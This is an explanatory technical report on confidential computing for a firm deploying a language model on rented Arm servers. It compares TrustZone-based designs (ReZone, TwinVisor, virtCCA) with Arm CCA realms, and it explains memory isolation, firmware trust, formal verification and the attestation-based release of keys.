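The trusted operating system could switch off any limits set in the address-space controller. ReZone therefore also uses a second controller, already present in many chips, that can block a request even if it carries the secure signal. Only a small separate microcontroller can change this second controller's settings. When Linux calls a program in a zone, the monitor pauses the other cores in the same cluster, flushes the caches and has the microcontroller block access to all memory outside the zone. The monitor authenticates its request to the microcontroller with a secret token that the trusted operating system cannot read.

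The developers built ReZone on an NXP i.MX 8M board and found suitable hardware in 13 of the 17 chips they examined. They also reviewed 80 critical vulnerabilities and dropped four that lacked detail. Based on the vulnerability reports rather than test attacks, they estimated that zones would contain 66 of the remaining 76, or 87%.

Switching between worlds took 72.5 microseconds with ReZone and 5.7 without it. A Bitcoin wallet, which spends much of its time doing other work, took about 1.5 times as long on average. The slowdown could be much worse for the firm, because its serving program runs all day and the other cores in the cluster would have to wait while it ran in a zone. ReZone also depends on the monitor being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against an operator that signed the monitor itself.

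### Unencrypted memory and missing attestation

The operator's staff can bypass all of this by reading the memory chips, because TrustZone does not require memory encryption. One partial software solution, described by Cerdeira and colleagues, is CaSE, which runs a trusted application entirely from the processor's cache and encrypts its state before writing it to main memory. The firm's weights are far too large to fit in the cache.

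The firm also has to know what it is sending its program to. A dishonest operator could imitate a secure world in ordinary software and ask for the program's decryption key. Secure boot doesn't help the firm detect this, because the chip checks the firmware's signature locally and doesn't report the result to the firm.

TrustZone has no hardware for securely reporting to a remote party what software the machine is running. A vendor can write attestation software for the secure world, but its reports are only as trustworthy as the firmware at EL3. An operator who controls that firmware can fake the report the firm expects. A server maker could add a security chip with its own signing key, but TrustZone defines no standard way for tenants to use one.

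### TwinVisor

Several of these problems come from how vendors use TrustZone, and researchers have shown that it can be used differently. The design that best addresses the objections to TrustZone puts the tenant's whole virtual machine in the secure world and uses a small monitor at S-EL2 to protect it.

Li and colleagues designed TwinVisor to do this with two hypervisors. The ordinary one, Linux's KVM, stays in the normal world and still allocates memory, schedules processor time and runs devices. The other, the S-visor, runs at S-EL2 and only protects the secure virtual machines. The S-visor has about 5,800 lines of code, and KVM needs changes to only 906 lines. The firm could run Linux and its existing serving program without rewriting either.

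The hard part is letting an untrusted hypervisor manage memory that it must not read. When the firm's virtual machine needs another page, TwinVisor works as follows:

1. The virtual machine tries to use an address that has no page behind it. The S-visor intercepts the fault and passes it to the ordinary hypervisor.
2. The ordinary hypervisor picks a free page and enters it in its own stage 2 tables, which the processor does not use for this virtual machine.
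3. The S-visor reads the proposed entry and checks that no other secure virtual machine owns the page.
4. The S-visor makes the page secure and copies the entry to the real tables in secure memory.
5. The virtual machine continues.

The ordinary hypervisor can choose which memory page the firm gets, but it loses access to that page before the firm stores anything in it. The S-visor also hides the virtual machine's registers, replacing the general-purpose ones with random values before it returns control to the ordinary hypervisor.

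The address-space controller supports only a few regions, so TwinVisor keeps secure memory contiguous. It allocates memory in 8 MB chunks and moves a region's boundary when a virtual machine needs more. If virtual machines shut down and leave gaps, the S-visor can move the remaining chunks together and return the free space to the normal world.

No commercial chip with S-EL2 was available at the time, so Li and colleagues built two prototypes. They used Arm's official simulator, with S-EL2 switched on, to check that the design worked, and a development board with a HiSilicon Kirin 990 chip to measure speed. On the board, they moved the S-visor to the normal world and imitated changes to the address-space controller with delays of the same length.

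On this board, a simple call from the virtual machine to the hypervisor took 5,644 processor cycles instead of 3,258, or 73% more. Real applications, including databases, a web server and a compilation of Linux, slowed by less than 5% because they spent little time switching worlds. Inference might slow down as little, since it consists mostly of long calculations. But the virtual machines in the main tests had only 512 MB of memory, and none ran a language model.

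Based on the measurements, allocating 16 GB for the firm's model would take roughly one second, or 26 seconds if the machine were short of memory and had to move other data first. Each new 8 MB chunk took about 874,000 cycles to allocate, or 25 million when memory was short, on a board running at 1.95 GHz. The delay would occur mainly at startup.

TwinVisor loads the virtual machine's kernel from an unencrypted file, which the host can read. The firm would have to keep its serving program on an encrypted disk and send the key after attestation. TwinVisor does not provide the hardware for this attestation and assumes that the server has it.

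### virtCCA

*virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach and adds the missing attestation. It imitates Arm CCA's interfaces on older hardware, so software needs few changes to move between the two systems. A small program called the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM) protects the virtual machines, while the ordinary hypervisor still decides when they run.

virtCCA handles memory more simply than TwinVisor. The server's owner chooses the size of the secure region in the firmware settings, and the TMM then divides the region among virtual machines. This avoids moving the boundaries, but other tenants cannot use any of the reserved memory that is left over.

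The system was built in two versions. On chips with S-EL2, the TMM runs there and separates virtual machines with stage 2 tables. Older chips lack stage 2 tables in the secure world, so the TMM runs at EL3 and makes each virtual machine's own page tables read-only. When the firm's kernel requests a change to an entry, the TMM first checks that the new page belongs to the firm. This version requires more changes to the guest operating system, including removing instructions that could switch to a different set of tables.

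Both versions ran on real servers. The first used S-EL2 on an early Armv8.4 machine with 64 cores and 64 GB of memory. The second used a server with 256 GB of memory and Huawei's Kunpeng 920 processor, which lacks S-EL2. On calculations without input or output, the average slowdown was 1.8% with S-EL2 and 0.8% without it.

The results for applications are less clear. The paper's text gives a slowdown of 29.7% for the Apache web server with S-EL2, but its raw figures imply about 15%. For the version without S-EL2, the text and the figures disagree even on whether Memcached and Hackbench became faster or slower. The raw figures work out as follows, compared with an ordinary virtual machine on the same server:

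| Application | With S-EL2 | Without S-EL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server) | 15% fewer requests | 26% more requests |
| Memcached (data cache) | 14% fewer operations | 68% more operations |
| Redis (database) | 1% fewer requests | 15% more requests |
| MongoDB (database) | 17% more operations | 24% fewer operations |
| Hackbench (scheduler test) | 4% more time | 17% more time |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains without S-EL2 to the missing layer of address translation. But the results are so scattered that they mainly suggest that computation adds little overhead and that input and output can add more. Each virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory, as in TwinVisor's main tests.

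For the firm, the more important addition is attestation. It relies on a security module in the chip, which holds a private signing key that the manufacturer installs during production. At startup, code in read-only memory measures the next piece of firmware by hashing it, and that firmware measures the pieces after it, including the TMM. The security module signs a report of these measurements with its key. The TMM then measures the firm's virtual machine and signs a second report with a different key, which the first report authenticates.

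The firm can start a virtual machine with no secrets in it, check both reports and only then send its program over an encrypted connection. An operator with the firmware signing key could still install a malicious monitor, but the monitor's hash would be different, so the firm could refuse to send the code. These checks largely fix the weakness in secure boot if the firm knows which hashes to expect and the operator did not make the chip. A bug in the genuine TMM would still be dangerous, because an attacker who used it to take over the TMM after startup could presumably sign false reports about virtual machines.

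Neither system protects the firm from everyone who works for the operator. Both assume an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor but has no physical access to the server, such as a remote hacker or an administrator who can only log in. The operator owns the server and can open it, and neither system encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Both also leave side-channel attacks out of their threat models and trust the firmware beneath them.

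### virtCCA on Huawei's Kunpeng servers

Huawei, which has a direct interest in virtCCA, employed five of the paper's ten authors and helped fund the research. The paper's tests show that the EL3 version can run on a Kunpeng 920 server. The paper does not name the processor in the server with S-EL2.

These tests used a working prototype, so they do not show what Huawei sells on Kunpeng servers today. A firm considering renting one should ask whether that model has S-EL2, whether its firmware includes a monitor like the TMM, and who holds the attestation keys. If Huawei ran the cloud as well as making the processor, the operator would sign the attestation with its own key, and the firm would be relying on the operator's word.

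### Where TrustZone is enough

TrustZone suits a cloud operator that wants to protect its own secrets from a compromised hypervisor. For example, the operator could keep the key that unlocks its servers' disks in a small secure-world service. It can install the service before Linux starts, and it doesn't mind that its own engineers sign the firmware or that its own staff can open the machine. The key uses almost no memory and could even stay inside the processor chip.

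An attacker who then took over the hypervisor could not copy the key but could still ask the service to decrypt data, so the operator should limit what the service will do and log its use. After removing the attacker, the operator could keep using the same key, unless the attacker had also found a bug in the secure world. Running fewer services there reduces that risk. Mordaunt likewise considers TrustZone the right tool for a handful of fixed platform services.

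The firm could also use TrustZone if it supplied the server itself, for example to an enterprise that wants to run the model next to its own records. The firm would sign the firmware, install its program at the factory and reserve enough secure memory for the model. The customer's administrators could control Linux without being able to read the program. They could still attack the memory chips, so the firm would have to trust the customer not to open the case. Companies already use TrustZone in a similar way. Forough and colleagues describe TrustZone as common in mobile and edge devices, where the manufacturer usually controls the secure world.

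## How Arm realms shut out the hypervisor

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) keeps TrustZone's single secure world and adds a separate world for tenants. The firm can run a whole virtual machine, called a realm, in this new world, with Linux and its existing serving program. The operator's hypervisor starts the realm, supplies its memory and decides when it runs, but cannot read the realm's contents.

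The hardware part of CCA is the Realm Management Extension (RME), an optional feature of Armv9 processors. RME adds two security states and a check on memory accesses, and firmware does most of the rest. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, written by a team of seven that includes three Arm employees, explains why the work is divided this way. Some existing features conflict with the idea of a realm, such as debug registers that let a hypervisor look into a virtual machine. Redefining each instruction for realms would have been an enormous job because Arm designed its instruction set over several decades. Simple hardware avoids that work but makes the security of every realm depend on firmware.

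### The four worlds

RME keeps TrustZone's normal and secure worlds and adds a realm world and a root world. Each has its own physical address space, so the processor treats page 5,000 as four different locations. In practice, the four spaces usually share one set of memory chips, and each page belongs to one of them at a time. Arm's guide to RME gives these access rules:

| World | What runs there | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
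|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hypervisor, host operating system, ordinary virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure | Trusted operating system and its services | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm | Realms and the firmware that manages them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root | Monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two bits in an EL3 register select the world for software at EL0, EL1 and EL2. Software cannot enter the root world by changing these bits, because the processor is in that world whenever it runs at EL3 and at no other time.

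On a processor with only TrustZone, EL3 belongs to the secure world, so a compromised trusted operating system could map the monitor's memory in the attacks that *ReZone* describes. With RME, the monitor can keep its code and data in root memory, which the trusted operating system cannot access.

Inside the realm world, the firm's virtual machine uses EL0 and EL1, as it would on an ordinary server. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), trusted firmware that creates and protects realms at the hypervisor's request, runs at EL2, where a hypervisor would normally be. The RMM doesn't schedule realms, choose their memory or drive the server's devices, so Li and colleagues expect it to be orders of magnitude smaller than a full hypervisor.

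A realm can read and write normal memory, which it needs for input and output, but the processor will not execute instructions from normal memory while in the realm world. The host therefore cannot put code in a shared buffer and have the firm's kernel run it from there.

### The granule protection table

TrustZone's address-space controller divides memory into a few large regions. RME instead uses a granule protection table, which has an entry for each granule, a small block of physical memory (4 KB in this example, the same as a page). The monitor keeps the table in root memory and can change entries while the server is running, so the operator doesn't have to reserve memory for realms at boot.

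The table usually has two levels. Each upper-level entry, which typically covers 1 GB, either assigns that whole region to one world or points to a lower-level table that describes each granule separately. According to Arm, each descriptor in the lower-level table holds 16 fields, one per granule. In Arm's *gpt_rme_private.h* (2022), each field is four bits wide, so a descriptor takes up 64 bits.

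The size of the table for the firm's model is then easy to work out:

- The model's 16 billion bytes, divided by 4,096 bytes per granule, give 3,906,250 granules.
- At four bits per granule, their entries take up 1,953,125 bytes, or about 2 MB.

The table is about 8,000 times smaller than the memory it describes. If neighbouring granules belong to the same world, the monitor can describe them with a single larger entry, which the processor can cache more efficiently.

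Four bits are enough to record that a granule belongs to the realm world, but not which realm owns it. Li and colleagues explain that recording each granule's owner in hardware would have required much more information and slowed address translation. The RMM therefore keeps its own table of what each granule is for. TF-RMM, the open-source reference version of the RMM, uses two bytes per granule for this, according to its *Change-log and Release notes*. That comes to about 8 MB for the firm's model.

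The granule protection table stops the hypervisor from reading any realm's memory, but it does not stop one realm from reading another's. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) isolates realms from each other with stage 2 translation tables, as a hypervisor does for ordinary virtual machines.

### The check after address translation

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the firm's memory because it writes the translation tables and nothing checks the result. RME adds a check. After the memory management unit translates an address, it looks up the granule in the protection table. If the translated address is in the normal address space but the table assigns the granule to the realm world, the processor blocks the access and reports a granule protection fault.

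The translation tables are also in memory, so the processor has to check its own reads of them. In Arm's example of a single load instruction in an ordinary virtual machine, the processor makes three checks while reading the tables, even with only one level of table at each stage, and then checks the address of the data itself. Repeating this for every access would be slow, so the processor caches recent translations together with the results of their checks.

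The protection table lets every world access some addresses. Most of these belong to memory and devices inside the chip, such as the boot memory, where the device itself or the wiring leading to it keeps the worlds separate. For example, the interrupt controller accepts requests from all worlds and controls which settings each request can access.

Devices such as network cards have their own memory management unit, the SMMU, which uses the same table. With basic RME, the SMMU blocks every device from realm memory. An extension called device assignment lets a realm give a particular device, such as a GPU, access to its memory. The SMMU has a separate switch for its granule checks, which only root-world firmware can access. If the switch is off, every device bypasses the checks.

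RME also requires the server to encrypt its external memory, so the firm's data does not leave the processor chip in plaintext.

### The life of a realm

The hypervisor manages realms by sending commands to the RMM. Each command goes through the monitor, which switches the processor to the realm world and back. In a presentation for Arm, Vafeiadi Bila (2024) sums up the commands as changing the state and ownership of granules. With the commands defined in Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024), the firm's realm would go through these steps:

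1. **Delegation.** The hypervisor picks a free granule and asks the RMM to take it. The RMM checks its own records and passes the request to the monitor. The monitor confirms that the granule is in the normal world and changes its entry in the protection table to realm.
2. **Creation.** The hypervisor asks for a new realm, supplying a few delegated granules and settings such as the size of the address space. The RMM uses one granule to describe the realm and at least one more for the top level of its translation tables.
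3. **Translation tables.** The hypervisor supplies more granules, and the RMM builds the remaining tables in them. The hypervisor can ask for a particular mapping, but cannot write to the tables.
4. **Starting image.** The RMM copies the first software from normal memory into the realm and measures it by hashing, so that the firm can check what was loaded.
5. **Virtual processors.** The RMM creates a record for each of the realm's virtual processors, in which it will save their registers.
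6. **Activation.** The hypervisor activates the realm. From then on, it can add empty memory but cannot choose the contents.
7. **Running.** The hypervisor asks the RMM to run a virtual processor. The RMM loads its registers and enters the realm, which runs until an interrupt, a fault or a request for help from the host. The RMM then saves the registers and returns control to the hypervisor.
8. **Shutdown.** The hypervisor removes the realm's virtual processors, data and tables before destroying the realm itself. The RMM wipes the granules, and the monitor returns them to the normal world.

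When a granule changes worlds, the firmware also has to remove old copies of its data from the processor's caches. If the host had recently written to page 5,000, for example, a cache could still hold that data and later write it over the firm's program. The firmware has to remove old address translations too, because they may include the result of an earlier check.

Trusted Firmware-A's *Granule Protection Tables Library* allows a granule to move only between the normal world and one of the other two, so it cannot go directly from the realm world to the secure world. Reassigning page 5,000 would therefore not expose the firm's program to the operator's own trusted operating system, because the RMM would wipe the page first.

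Li and colleagues describe wiping as filling the granule with zeros. Arm's specification requires only that nobody can work out the old contents from the new ones, and it includes a warning to programmers not to assume that fresh memory contains zeros. The firm's software should therefore initialise its memory itself.

In version 1.0 of the specification, the hypervisor delegates memory one granule at a time and then adds each granule to the realm with another command, so 16 GB takes about 7.8 million commands. Version 2.0 adds commands that cover whole ranges of memory and lets the RMM use the host's page size, according to Price (2026), in *[PATCH v13 00/48] arm64*, a set of proposed changes to Linux. With 64 KB pages, the model would need only about 244,000 granules.

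Version 2.0 also lets the RMM request more memory partway through a command, or pause a long command so that the host can handle an interrupt. Version 2.0 was still in beta in July 2026, when Price (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/37] arm64*, updated the Linux changes to match it.

### What the host controls and what it cannot read

Arm's specification separates the right to manage a realm's resources from the right to access them. The hypervisor still decides how much memory the firm's realm gets, which granules make up that memory, and which processor cores run the realm. It can also stop running the realm or take back its memory at any time, so an operator can share a server among tenants much as it does now.

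But the hypervisor can't use these powers to see or change the firm's data. The RMM guarantees the confidentiality and integrity of a realm's private memory and registers, including the program counter and stack pointer. When a virtual processor stops, the hypervisor receives only what it needs to continue. For example, if the firm's program sends a value to a virtual device that the host provides, the host receives that value, but the other general-purpose registers remain hidden.

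If a memory chip fails, the host can learn the address and type of the error so that it can stop using the faulty part, but the error report cannot include the contents of the realm's memory.

The host could still threaten the serving program's integrity by taking back memory. If the hypervisor removed a page of the firm's program and put a blank page at the same address, the program might continue with missing instructions or data. The RMM prevents this by marking the address as destroyed when the hypervisor removes the page. If the program tries to use that address, its virtual processor stops and cannot get past that point. The hypervisor can supply another page, but the program can't use it unless the realm has agreed to the change.

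The guest operating system has to take part in this protection. When a realm starts, the host gives it an address range to use as memory, and the realm requests that the RMM make the whole range usable. A malicious host might already have removed part of the starting image and replaced it with unknown contents, which the realm would accept if it approved the whole range. Arm therefore provides an option that makes the request fail for any address marked as destroyed, and the firm's guest operating system should use it.

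### Shared buffers for input and output

The firm's program has to receive prompts and send replies, usually through a network card that the host controls. The card cannot access realm memory, so the realm and the host exchange data through normal memory.

A realm's address space has two halves. The RMM maps addresses in the lower, protected half only to realm memory, while the host can map normal memory into the upper, unprotected half. The top bit of an address shows which half it is in, so the guest operating system can check this bit to determine whether it is using private memory. If addresses are 40 bits long, each half covers 512 GB.

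A prompt would reach the model as follows:

1. The customer's computer encrypts the prompt with a key that it shares with the firm's program.
2. The host receives the encrypted prompt from the network and puts it in a shared buffer.
3. The guest operating system reads the buffer through an unprotected address and copies the prompt to private memory.
4. The firm's program decrypts the prompt there and runs the model.

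The reply goes back the same way, and the program encrypts it before copying it to the shared buffer. The realm must also encrypt anything it saves to the host's disks.

The host can also change a shared buffer while the realm is reading it, so the realm should copy a message to private memory before checking it, as Hafnium does. The host may withdraw the buffer, so the realm's software has to handle faults when it uses unprotected addresses.

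Ordinary device drivers might not be designed to withstand a hostile host. CCA keeps the host out of private memory, but it cannot stop a malicious message from exploiting a network driver bug to take over the guest operating system.

### The hypervisor tries to read realm memory

Suppose again that the firm's decrypted program is in page 5,000, but this time the page belongs to a realm. The hypervisor makes the same attempt to read it as it did with TrustZone:

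1. It maps page 5,000 in its own translation tables and tries to read it. As before, the memory management unit produces an address in the normal address space.
2. The processor looks up page 5,000 in the granule protection table and finds that it belongs to the realm world.
3. The two worlds do not match, so the processor blocks the read and reports a granule protection fault.

When the hypervisor tries to access a realm's memory, the memory management unit blocks the request before it leaves the core, whereas TrustZone's address-space controller blocked such requests after they had gone out on the bus. Cache tags still stop the hypervisor from reading a cached copy.

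The host's software determines what happens after the fault. Price, in *[PATCH v12 02/46] arm64*, describes how Linux would handle it. If an ordinary program on the host caused the fault, Linux would send the program an error signal, which normally ends it. If the fault occurred while the processor was reading translation tables, Linux would treat it as a bug in its own kernel.

The hypervisor has other ways to attack page 5,000, but the same hardware and firmware block them:

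- **Changing the protection table.** The table is in root memory, and only software at EL3 can change it.
- **Taking the page back.** The RMM returns an error while the realm is using the page. The hypervisor can remove it from the realm first, but then the RMM wipes it.
- **Giving the page to another realm.** The operator could start a realm of its own and ask the RMM to add page 5,000 to it. The RMM refuses because the firm's realm already owns the page.
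- **Copying the page with a network card.** The SMMU checks the card's request against the protection table and blocks it.

The RMM needs its own records to stop the second and third attacks, because the hardware would allow two realms to use the same page.

### The secure world tries to read realm memory

With TrustZone alone, the trusted operating system could read any ordinary virtual machine's memory by setting the NS bit in its translation tables to 1. If it now tries to read page 5,000 the same way, the memory management unit produces an address in the normal address space, but the protection table assigns the page to the realm world, so the processor blocks the read.

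Setting the bit to 0 produces an address in the secure address space, which doesn't match realm memory either. The secure world's tables have no setting for realm memory. A secure-world hypervisor such as Hafnium has the same limit, because its stage 2 tables can map only secure or normal memory.

This means the firm does not have to trust the operator's trusted operating system or rely on it being free of bugs. A malicious tenant also cannot use its realm to read the secure world, so an operator has much less reason to keep tenants out of the realm world than out of the secure world.

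The monitor can still read page 5,000. EL3's translation tables have two bits that can select any of the four address spaces. If the monitor selects the realm address space, the check succeeds and the processor returns the firm's code.

### What the tenant still has to trust

The firm has to trust the processor and the memory system around it, including the SMMU and the encryption hardware. If a chip failed to check some type of memory access, correct firmware could not make up for it.

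It also has to trust the monitor, which can change the protection table, and the RMM, which can access every realm's memory. Arm designed the firmware to limit the harm from a bug in either one. Unlike Linux, the RMM and the monitor do not keep all physical memory mapped in their address spaces. The RMM maps a granule only while using it. The monitor maps only its code, a small stack and the protection table, and it never uses a number supplied by other software as a memory address. These measures make bugs harder to exploit, but an attacker who gained full control of the monitor could add new mappings.

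According to its release notes, more recent versions of TF-RMM also run the attestation code and random number generator at EL0, a lower privilege level, so a bug in either gives an attacker less direct access to realms. But the firmware is also growing, and now includes an SMMU driver, support for assigning devices to realms, and a way to update the RMM without restarting the server.

The release notes for version 0.9.0 list several fixed errors. One, a copying mistake in the source code, leaked a realm's timer to the host. Another, an off-by-one error in a check, allowed access beyond the end of a data structure. Both were in the code that supports planes, a newer feature that divides one realm into several isolated parts. A leaked timer reveals far less than a leak of the firm's program would, but it shows that a small mistake in the RMM can break confidentiality even if the hardware works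 correctly.

As with TrustZone, security also depends on who signs the firmware. RME cannot stop a malicious monitor signed by the cloud operator, so the firm has to rely on attestation to show that the monitor's hash is different before sending any secrets.

### The formal verification of early CCA firmware

Because so much depends on the firmware, Li and colleagues set out to prove it correct. They used Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to verify the C and Arm assembly code in an early prototype of the CCA firmware, including the RMM. They presented the work in 2022 at OSDI, a computer systems research conference, and called it the first proof of a confidential computing architecture's security guarantees.

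To prove the firmware secure, the researchers first wrote a layered specification of what it should do and proved that the code follows it. They then proved that the specification's top layer behaves in the same way as an idealised secure machine, whose definition rules out any behavior that would break a realm's confidentiality or integrity. This holds even if the hypervisor is hostile and controls all of the server's resources.

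Coq checks the proof, so readers have to trust only about 200 lines of specification. They can learn what the proof guarantees, including what "confidentiality" means here, by reading those lines instead of the whole proof or the firmware.

The hardest part was proving that the translation tables stay correct when several cores change them at once. The RMM locks one level of a table, then locks the next level before releasing the first, so different cores can work on different parts. Li and colleagues had to develop new techniques to verify this locking scheme in a real system. They also found several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed and used to improve the firmware.

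The proof leaves out some important attacks:

- physical attacks, such as chilling the memory chips or probing their wires
- side channels, such as inferring secrets from timing
- attacks in which software causes hardware errors
- attacks on availability, which CCA does not try to prevent
- mistakes by the tenant's own software that reveal its data

It also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. No processor with RME was available at the time, so the researchers ran the firmware on Arm's software model of one. They estimated its speed on an Arm development board, which had no granule protection table and could not enforce the protection.

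For a firm renting a server today, the largest limitation of the 2022 proof is that it covers only the prototype. The code has changed a lot since then, and a cloud operator may use its own version. The TF-RMM developers also use CBMC, a tool that searches C code for violations of stated rules, but in version 0.8.0 they still listed wider coverage as future work. The proof is therefore good evidence that the basic design can keep out a hostile hypervisor, but it does not guarantee that the RMM on a particular server has no bugs.

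### Realms compared with TrustZone, SEV-SNP and TDX

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX also protect whole virtual machines from the host. To a tenant, they are much more like realms than TrustZone is, but the companies divide the work between hardware and firmware differently.

AMD's processors keep a hardware-checked table that records which virtual machine owns each page, and a separate security processor manages the encryption keys. In AMD's original design, the hypervisor can still read a protected page but gets only encrypted data, whereas on Arm the read causes a fault. Intel's design is closer to Arm's. Trusted software called the TDX module runs in a special processor mode and does much the same job as the RMM.

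The designs also differ in who supplies the trusted firmware. AMD and Intel sign the firmware that protects virtual machines on their chips. Arm publishes a reference version of the RMM, but other companies build the chips and servers, and any of them may build and sign the firmware. A cloud operator that designs its own Arm processor could therefore supply the hypervisor, the RMM and the chip.

Li and colleagues state that only physical memory limits the number of realms on a server. Version 1.0 of Arm's specification does set a limit of 65,536, because it gives each realm a unique 16-bit number, but a server would normally run out of memory long before reaching it.

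| | TrustZone | Arm realms | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Chip maker, server maker and companies they approve | Any tenant, if the operator offers it | Any tenant, if the operator offers it | Any tenant, if the operator offers it |
| Number of environments | One secure world, which S-EL2 can divide into partitions | In practice, as many as fit in memory | Limited by the number of encryption keys | Limited by the number of encryption keys |
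| Software it shuts out | Everything in the normal world, including the hypervisor | Hypervisor, host operating system, secure world and other realms | Hypervisor, host operating system, boot firmware and other virtual machines | Hypervisor, host operating system, boot firmware and other virtual machines |
| Firmware the tenant must trust | Monitor and any software that controls the secure world | Monitor and RMM | AMD's security processor firmware | Intel's TDX module and supporting firmware |
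| Memory encryption | Not required | Required, with separate encryption for each world and, as an option, for each realm | Separate key for each virtual machine | Separate key for each virtual machine |
| Attestation | No standard hardware support | Signed report on the platform and the realm | Signed report that the tenant can trace to AMD | Signed report that the tenant can trace to Intel |

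## How secret code and keys get into a realm: attestation and key release

The firm's secret code cannot be part of a realm's starting image, because the host supplies that image. The firm has to send in the encrypted code later and check the realm before handing over the key.

### Why the host can read the starting image

Version 1.0 of the RMM specification (Arm, 2024) defines a command, RMI_DATA_CREATE, for loading a realm's starting image. The host gives the RMM the address of a source granule, and the RMM copies its contents into realm memory. The command fails unless the source is in normal memory, which the hypervisor can read.

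The beta of version 2.0 uses RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP_INIT for the same job. According to TF-RMM's *RTT map/unmap flows*, this command also copies one granule at a time from normal memory and works only on a realm that the host has not yet activated.

The firm's best option is to start the realm with a small loader that contains nothing secret. The serving program and weights stay encrypted on the operator's disks until the loader obtains the key. Encrypting the image the host loads would not keep its contents secret, because the host would also load the decryption program and any key inside it.

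This works only if the firm can tell that the key request comes from its own loader and that the loader is running in a real realm. The first check relies on the RMM's measurement of the image.

### How the RMM measures a realm

The realm initial measurement (RIM) is a single hash that covers everything the host did to build the realm. The RMM calculates a first value from some of the realm's settings. It then updates the value whenever the host adds a granule of the image, creates a virtual processor that is ready to run, or changes which protected addresses the realm can use as memory. For a granule of the image, the update is:

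new RIM = H(type, length, old RIM, address, flags, H(contents))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A loader image of 40 MB fills about 10,000 granules, so the RMM repeats this calculation about 10,000 times. Changing any byte of the image changes the final value, and so does loading a correct granule at the wrong address, because the address is part of the calculation.

The host can have the RMM skip measuring a granule's contents, and the RMM then uses zero in place of their hash. The host still can't load altered code undetected, because the flags record its request, which changes the RIM.

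The RIM also depends on the order of the host's commands, so loading the same granules in a different order produces a different RIM, even though the finished realm is identical. Arm therefore requires the realm's owner and the host to agree on the order in advance. The *Realm Virtual Machine specification* proposes fixed rules for the order, so that a verifier can work out the expected RIM without the host's help.

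The RIM cannot change once the host activates the realm. *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes it as the realm's stable identity. Each realm also has four realm extensible measurements (REMs) for software that arrives later, which all start at zero. Software inside the realm can add a hash to a REM but cannot erase what earlier software added. The loader can use a REM to record which serving program it decrypted.

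### The attestation token

The firm cannot read these measurements directly and has no reason to trust the host's report of them, so the realm requests an attestation token from the RMM. The token is a signed set of statements about the realm and the server. Like virtCCA's pair of reports, it has two parts with separate signatures.

The platform part covers the server. As the server starts, the boot loader measures each piece of firmware and sends the result to a protected component that Arm calls Hardware Enforced Security (HES), which stores it out of reach of other software. The HES produces the platform part and signs it with the platform attestation key. The realm part covers the firm's virtual machine, and the RMM signs it with the realm attestation key.

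Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, list the contents in a draft that follows the beta of version 2.0. These matter most to the firm:

| Part | Content | What the firm can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Software components | The hash and signer of each piece of firmware, including the RMM |
| Platform | Lifecycle state | Whether the server is in its secured state or open to debugging |
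| Platform | Configuration | Hardware options, such as how well the server protects its memory chips |
| Platform | Implementation and instance IDs | The type of platform, and which attestation key signed this part |
| Platform | Nonce | The hash of the realm attestation key |
| Realm | RIM and REMs | Which image the realm started with and what it loaded later |
| Realm | Challenge | Whether the RMM made the token in response to this request |
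| Realm | Public key | The key for checking the realm part's signature |

The platform nonce is a hash of the realm attestation key, which binds the two parts together. Suppose the operator runs a malicious RMM on server A. The RMM could sign any realm part, but server A's platform part would list the malicious RMM's hash. If the operator attached a clean platform part from server B instead, the verifier would reject the token, because that part contains the hash of server B's key, not of the key that signed the realm part.

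The firm sends a fresh random number, called the challenge, with each request, and the RMM puts it in the realm part of the token before signing. This prevents replay, in which the host saves a token from a healthy server and presents it again months later. The challenge field holds 64 bytes, and Arm recommends that at least 32 of them be unique.

The challenge appears only in the realm part, so the platform part may be much older. The RMM obtains the platform part from the HES when the RMM starts. Islet, an open-source project with its own version of the RMM, keeps a copy for later tokens because requesting a new one each time would be slow. Frost and colleagues also allow a direct design, in which the HES signs a hash of the realm's details on every request. Both parts are then equally fresh, and the RMM needs no signing key.

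### Checking the token

A verifier is a program that checks tokens and reports whether they are acceptable. To check the platform part of a token, it needs two inputs from outside, according to IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026). These are the hashes of approved firmware, called reference values, and the public key for checking the platform signature. The public key has to come from someone who knows that the matching private key is inside a genuine chip.

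The firm can calculate the expected RIM itself, since it built the loader. It gets the firmware hashes from whoever builds the firmware, or compiles the source code and compares the results.

A token can also include the address of a suggested verification service. An attacker could forge a token with the address of a service that approves everything. The firm should use the suggestion only to choose from a list of services it already trusts, as Frost and colleagues advise.

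### Loading the serving program, step by step

The firm prepares three things before it rents the server. It builds a loader image with Linux, the loader program and a certificate for recognising the firm's own key service. It encrypts the serving program and weights with a 32-byte disk key, using a method that also detects changes, and uploads the result to the operator's storage. It then sets up a verifier and a key service on a computer outside the operator's cloud. The loading works as follows:

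1. The hypervisor creates the realm and loads the image. It can read all of it, including the certificate, but none of it is secret. If the hypervisor swaps in a certificate for a fake key service, the RIM changes and the check in step 5 fails.
2. The loader opens a connection to the key service using TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and checks the service's certificate. The host carries the traffic, so it sees the destination and timing but not the contents. If it redirects the connection to a fake service, the certificate check fails. The real service replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
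3. The loader hashes this number together with a value that both ends derive from the connection's secret keys. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, which fill the challenge field. The loader passes the hash to the RMM and collects the token. The host may notice pauses when it handles interrupts, but it cannot replace the challenge, because the request goes straight from the realm to the RMM.
4. The loader sends the token over the connection. The host sees encrypted data. Altering the data breaks the connection, and submitting a token saved from another session fails because the challenge is different.
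5. The verifier checks both signatures, the link between the two parts, the firmware hashes, the lifecycle state, the RIM and the challenge. It runs on the firm's own computer, so the host can neither watch nor interfere. If anything is wrong, the key service sends no key.
6. The key service sends the disk key over the same connection. The host sees a short encrypted message, and if it changes the message, the connection ends.
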